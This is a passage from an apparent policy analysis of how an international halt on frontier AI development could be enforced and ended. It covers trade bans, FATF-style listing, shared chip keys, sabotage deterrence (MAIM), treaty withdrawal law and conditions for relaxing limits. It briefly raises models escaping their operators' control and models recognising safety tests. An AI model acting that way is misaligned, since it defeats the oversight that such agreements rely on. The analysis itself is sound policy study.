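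The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how trade measures can give countries a reason to join a treaty. It required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later restricted exports to non-members and trade with them in some products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

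It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade measures, because chemical companies had also developed substitutes and richer countries paid poorer ones several billion dollars to switch. The treaty did not prevent all cheating. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

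A similar ban on AI trade would benefit from the narrow chip supply chain, and MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stay outside the agreement. But a state that refused to halt because it expected a decisive lead would care less about lost trade than refrigerator manufacturers did.

### Listing by other governments

Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Its members assess one another and can put a country on a public list. A country on the "grey list" has committed to correct weaknesses by agreed dates and faces closer monitoring, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The blacklist is for more serious cases. In October, FATF was still asking governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply stricter checks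 to business with Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

FATF cannot fine a country, so banks do most of the enforcing. Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, describes how foreign banks move business away from a listed country, whose own banks then lobby for new laws. According to *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), this works only if investors trust the body that draws up the list and the listed country needs their money.

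The evidence on the lists' financial effects is mixed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, found that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. For Malta, that would have been nearly €250 million, according to The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted*. But *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case Ruchala and Nance, 2021), an early draft, found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. Countries may be reforming for other reasons, such as embarrassment.

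Many listed countries do reform. FATF took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list in June 2026 and four more countries off it in October, while putting Vietnam on notice for slow progress (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Iran and North Korea, however, have been on the blacklist for years. Listing therefore seems to work best on governments that want to stay in the financial system.

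A list of countries that had ignored an AI halt could matter to investors, because frontier developers need enormous outside capital. It would matter less to the two main AI powers, which have large capital markets. They might also keep themselves off the list. Tax Justice Network's *IMF challenges ineffective FATF approach to money laundering* (2023), from a group that campaigns against tax havens, calls FATF's approach biased and points to unexplained financial flows in Germany, France and Belgium. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted the country.

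### Sanctions and the Security Council

Governments could also impose sanctions directly or refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto a measure against themselves or an ally. A referral would therefore be useful mainly against a smaller state that neither wanted to protect.

Sanctions against nuclear programmes have a mixed record. UN sanctions were part of the pressure that led Iran to accept limits on its programme in 2015, whereas North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Both cases took years, but an AI developer might need only months to train a dangerous model.

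Under ordinary treaty penalties, the great powers would have little material reason to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that their main reason would be reputation, which matters more if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other. The paper describes these gains as uncertain.

### Shared keys to data centres

The same paper mentions a stronger arrangement, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. One way to do this would be to make chips that run only with a current permit, a digital code that each key-holder must sign. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could stop a data centre by refusing to renew its permit. With weekly permits, the chips could run for up to a week after a refusal. Hourly permits would allow a much faster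 halt, but a brief network failure might shut down every data centre at once.

This would change the compliance condition, because the other side could end a violation without imposing a penalty larger than the gain. It would also give each government a weapon. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, China could switch off American data centres that had nothing to do with a dangerous model, and hospitals and banks might depend on them by then. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, but it would have less effect on the country that relied less on AI.

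A vote could reduce the danger. If five countries held keys and any three could keep a data centre running, no single government could shut it down. But a violator with two allies could keep its own data centres running. Keys also couldn't stop chips that lack the locking mechanism, including old chips and any a government had hidden. Governments would probably insist on exempting military data centres, the ones a rival would most want to stop.

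### The escalating measures in MIRI's draft

Enforcement in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins with consultation. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If consultation fails, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Since the United States and China both sit on the Council, a finding against either would be difficult to get.

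Protective Actions include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Any party may take them without the Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. It should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it can skip these in an emergency. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

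Scher and colleagues point out that states have already used sabotage and military strikes without a treaty to limit them. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat of such action in a treaty makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to forbid misuse, such as annexing territory.

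The draft's legal basis is weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the danger might be years away. A review after the event is also a poor safeguard, because discovering that the evidence was wrong would not rebuild the data centre or bring back the people killed in it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and evidence about what a model might do would be even harder to judge.

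### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could hold one another back by sabotage even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that races for dominance to provoke its rivals, which would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of its AI. The rivals could start with spying, then covertly tamper with training runs, and then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. Missile strikes on data centres would be close to a last resort. They argue that no state would start the race knowing this, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

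Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a conditional halt that depends on goodwill. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. Such a threat could support a treaty, since a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors show that its data centres were harmless. They also want governments to agree on what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres away from cities and develop joint off-switches.

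The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, and fears that two governments watching each other for an unclear signal would be prone to strike by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress.

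Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage should start when AI systems design their successors without human involvement, which they think would leave months or years to respond. They add that a vague line can still deter, noting that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. This answer is reasonable for the extreme case but less convincing for a gradual acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic, where people still do much of the important work.

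Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise another objection, which follows from the compliance condition. A state loses its project whether it halts or races and is sabotaged, so if the saboteurs do no further damage, it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face harsher measures if it persisted. The deterrent would then be the threat of those harsher measures, which are also the most likely to start a war.

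### Why the nuclear comparison may fail

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack because the victim could still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a prize would have to be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *π* is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth at least 910 to justify a strike, about nine times the damage. Few prizes are worth that much, so both sides wait.

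The paper argues that an AI race lacks this restraint, because a state that wins control of a dominant AI need not fear retaliation from the loser. If *D* falls to zero, the prize has to be worth only 10. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the catastrophe too, so a state that holds back alone is still not safe. States that threaten sabotage are trying to restore the deterrent by acting before anyone wins. The threat would work badly if the leading state could protect its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

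### The risk of war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI was clearly improving itself very fast, and they compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if it thought a rival's AI threatened its survival.

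This complicates a disclosure duty. If a government reports that a company's AI has started to improve itself rapidly, it may be telling its rival that it is time to strike. Reporting would be much safer if the halt began first and the rival could verify the halt within days.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering and protect their infrastructure against attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. These measures would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would not enforce a halt, and a well-protected data centre would be harder to shut down if its owner lost control of a model. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and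 unevenly, leaving time to adapt, but the acceleration of 2026 makes that assumption less safe.

### Abuse by powerful states and the position of outsiders

Powerful states could enforce all these measures against weaker states much more easily than against each other. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States could bomb a data centre in a small country at little risk to itself, and would sit on the Council that reviewed the attack. A government might also exaggerate a danger to destroy a competitor. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the plan's monitoring for authoritarian ends, but argue that racing is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others will mainly see the plan as a new reason for large countries to attack small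 ones.

States outside the agreement have a particular grievance, because the draft would allow members to attack them for training a large model even though they would be breaking no promise. MIRI hopes to avoid such attacks by making it very difficult to develop frontier AI outside the agreement. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost the whole chip supply, including the advanced memory that a few Korean and American companies make, so outsiders could not easily replace chips as they wore out. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and would offer AI researchers paid work in safer fields so that fewer moved abroad.

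This could hold back most countries for years, though better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips they needed. MIRI acknowledges a more immediate danger, which is that if an outsider rushed to build superintelligence and the members were not sure they could stop it, some might abandon the agreement and join the race.

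## How a halt ends

Governments are less likely to abandon an agreement that gives them a lawful way to loosen it. They are also less likely to start a halt if they cannot see how it would end, because a longer halt costs more. In the earlier worked example, a 90-day halt cost $100 billion and was worthwhile if the model had more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that an oversight body could renew the halt every 90 days, and that a longer halt cost proportionately more but averted no more of the danger:

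| Chance of each renewal | Average length | Average cost | Halting pays if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 days | $100 billion | 2% |
| 50% | 180 days | $200 billion | 4% |
| 80% | 450 days | $500 billion | 10% |
| 95% | About 5 years | $2 trillion | 40% |

The flagged model in that example had a 15% chance of being dangerous. A regulator would halt it in the first three cases but not in the last, where the halt is too hard to lift to be worth starting.

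An exit that is too easy causes a different problem, because a government will hesitate to hold back if its rival can leave overnight. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those that required relatively long notice of withdrawal. The right to withdraw protects a state if its circumstances change, and the notice period protects it from sudden exits by others. However, few of the treaties had long notice periods, and states are much more tempted to win an AI race than to cheat on a pollution treaty.

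### Four kinds of ending

| What ends | Who may resume work | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| The halt on one developer | That developer | All general limits |
| Part of a general limit | Every developer, up to the new limit | The agreement and its inspections |
| The agreement | Everyone | National law |
| One state's membership | Developers in that state, if its own law allows | The agreement among the other states |

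Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* deals mainly with general limits. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens a restriction and "termination condition" for one that ends the whole agreement.

One state's withdrawal can also end the agreement for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, explicitly allowed this. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired for all its members two years later. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably end if either withdrew, whatever its terms.

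### Proof that one model is safe

The invented clause at the start lifts a halt once the oversight body confirms that the developer has found and corrected the cause. Testers can check the correction by recreating the conditions of the incident many times. If the model behaves well in all of 300 independent replays, they can be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than about 1% of the time. That rate may still be too high, because about 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack, and 1% of them would be 12 agents. Testers would need about 3,600 clean replays to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,200, and even those would be weak evidence if the model recognised them as tests.

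This kind of evidence suits a halt on one developer, because the oversight body has a particular fault to look for. It is a poor reason to relax a general limit, since a larger model may have faults that the smaller one lacked. An authority could instead approve larger models one at a time while keeping the limit for everyone else. It would need a safety case for each model, with all the difficulties of testing.

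### Finke's four tests

Finke surveyed the exit rules of the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets exact criteria for ending it entirely. They mostly specify how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The lack of criteria for ending a treaty is unsurprising for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to lift, but it means the drafters of a temporary AI limit have little to copy.

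Finke therefore proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** The condition is met only if the risk has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it by any means available.
- **Sovereignty:** Each state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- **Verifiability:** All parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

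The tests appear here in Finke's order of importance. The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care relatively more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke grades the candidates as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
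| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. No candidate scores high on both accuracy and verifiability, and some grades are debatable. The high verifiability grade for an absence of incidents seems too high, since the victim of the Medicare breach didn't notice it. As Finke points out, someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose, and a period without incidents under a limit is weak evidence that development would be safe without it.

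### A date, an expert verdict or a solved problem

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but it has no connection with the danger. Developers who expected the halt to expire could spend the last year buying chips and preparing their largest training runs. A date works better as a deadline for deciding whether to extend the halt. START I, for example, was to last 15 years unless the parties agreed to extend it.

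Ending a halt when experts agree that it is safe would track the danger more closely, but only if experts could agree. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese specialists today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A treaty would also have to define agreement. If it required 95% of a council to approve lifting the limit, a few cautious members could keep it in place for decades. If it required only a bare majority, the council might lift the limit while almost half the experts still expected a disaster.

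The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved particular technical problems. Finke discusses three possible goals:

- **Mathematical proof:** Researchers extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements. Many AI developers treat this as unachievable.
- **Resistance to misuse:** Paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one study, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.
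- **Explained behaviour:** Researchers identify all the concepts a model uses and show that these account for its output. They have not agreed on a precise test for this.

These goals are clearer than "safe enough", but each covers only part of the danger. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon might still escape its operators' control. Finke does not recommend any of these goals as sufficient alone. A strict training limit could also slow progress toward them, because some safety methods may need testing on larger models than the limit allows.

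### Two different defaults

Finke would postpone the choice of conditions for relaxing the limit. The limit would apply immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of specifying details later from the ozone treaties, in which governments committed mainly to research in 1985 and agreed binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke wants the limits to come first.

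Finke proposes that the agreement "should end after 5 years". The weak point is that it would then end even if the parties agreed on nothing, so a government that wanted it to end could refuse both the conditions and an extension.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default because it has no end date. Amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation existed. They would also want a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

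This list probably captures the danger better than a date would, but nearly every item on it requires judgement. Finke also warns that if a global project had to include a particular state, that state could keep the agreement in force by refusing to join. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Anyone who considers the danger modest will prefer Finke's default.

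### Leaving under the law of treaties

A state may want to leave before any of these conditions is met. The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. A state can leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

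Lawyers disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* describes an early proposal by Humphrey Waldock under which disarmament treaties would have continued indefinitely. The final convention left out his proposal. But a halt in AI training resembles disarmament, so a state would struggle to argue that it could leave an agreement with no exit clause.

Article 60 of the convention also lets a party suspend its own obligations if another party's serious violation "radically changes the position of every party". A secret frontier training run would probably qualify. The state that wants to suspend must first notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency.

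Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and drafters are already planning for this one, so an explicit exit clause would be more reliable.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

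Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* discusses this clause.

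North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule about suspending a notice and using the remaining day later.

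Other governments never settled whether North Korea had validly withdrawn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a general view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, after a full three months. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan still considered North Korea bound after that date because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure. Under Helfer's general rule, a state that tries to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions remains a party. China and Russia blocked an American-led attempt to agree a Security Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

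An AI agreement could easily close the loophole by providing that a suspended notice lapses and that the state must start again, but making the notice period useful would be much harder. Other governments had more than three years between North Korea's announcement and its first nuclear test, and still did not prevent the test. With AI, they might have only months. The NPT still faces this problem. On 23 November 2026, RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported that Iran had drafted several bills to leave the treaty and was waiting for its leaders to decide.

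### Four months' notice or twelve?

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and started building a data centre for them, members would need to be free to respond before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, since only about 28% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

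The calculation assumes a limit close to the size of today's frontier training runs, but the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about 23 days, and an outsider could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that shorter construction times would change the answer. Finke would also leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

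Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, mainly to protect the states that remain. During that time, the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, the others could still take Protective Actions against it. These terms would be a strong safeguard if the state complied, but a government that was leaving to race would have a strong reason to keep its chips. If it kept them, it would not need to build anything, so even Finke's four months might give its rivals little time to catch up.

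One advantage of a long notice period is that the government may change before it expires. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the exit took effect only in November 2020. A new president brought the country back 107 days later.

### Would progress jump when the limit ended?

Critics of a pause argue that it would store up progress and release it all at once. Chip factories would keep working and researchers would keep having ideas, so developers could make a huge leap as soon as the limit ended. Suppose that during a five-year pause, the computing power available for a training run grew fourfold each year and algorithms became three times as efficient. The first run afterwards could have the effect of

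4⁵ × 3⁵ ≈ 250,000

times as much computation as the largest run before the pause. Without a pause, developers would reach the same point over five years and could notice problems along the way.

The jump would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into algorithms. If each year available computing power doubled and algorithms improved by half, the factor would be about 240, which is still a large jump for a single training run.

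The usual reply is that governments can raise the limit in steps, as Finke envisions. Ten doublings, one every six months, would take the limit from 10²⁴ to about 10²⁷ FLOP in five years. With algorithms improving threefold each year, effective computation would grow about twelvefold a year, close to the long-run pace before any pause. Doubling the limit once a year would leave more time for tests between steps. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could test models trained within the limit and use the results to revise it.

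Ending the halt in steps answers the objection only while the agreement holds. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, its former members would have all the accumulated chips and no limit on how they used them. Scher and colleagues considered whether governments should dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to leave the chips in use to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they accept that a state that broke the agreement could move faster as a result.

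The objection has little force against a 90-day halt on one model, because even at the twelvefold yearly rate, effective computation would not quite double in that time. It matters much more for a pause lasting decades, so some people who want slower development would raise the limit gradually from the beginning. Researchers would then have more capable models to study and to help with safety work, but the plan would fail if those models became dangerous before anyone could tell.
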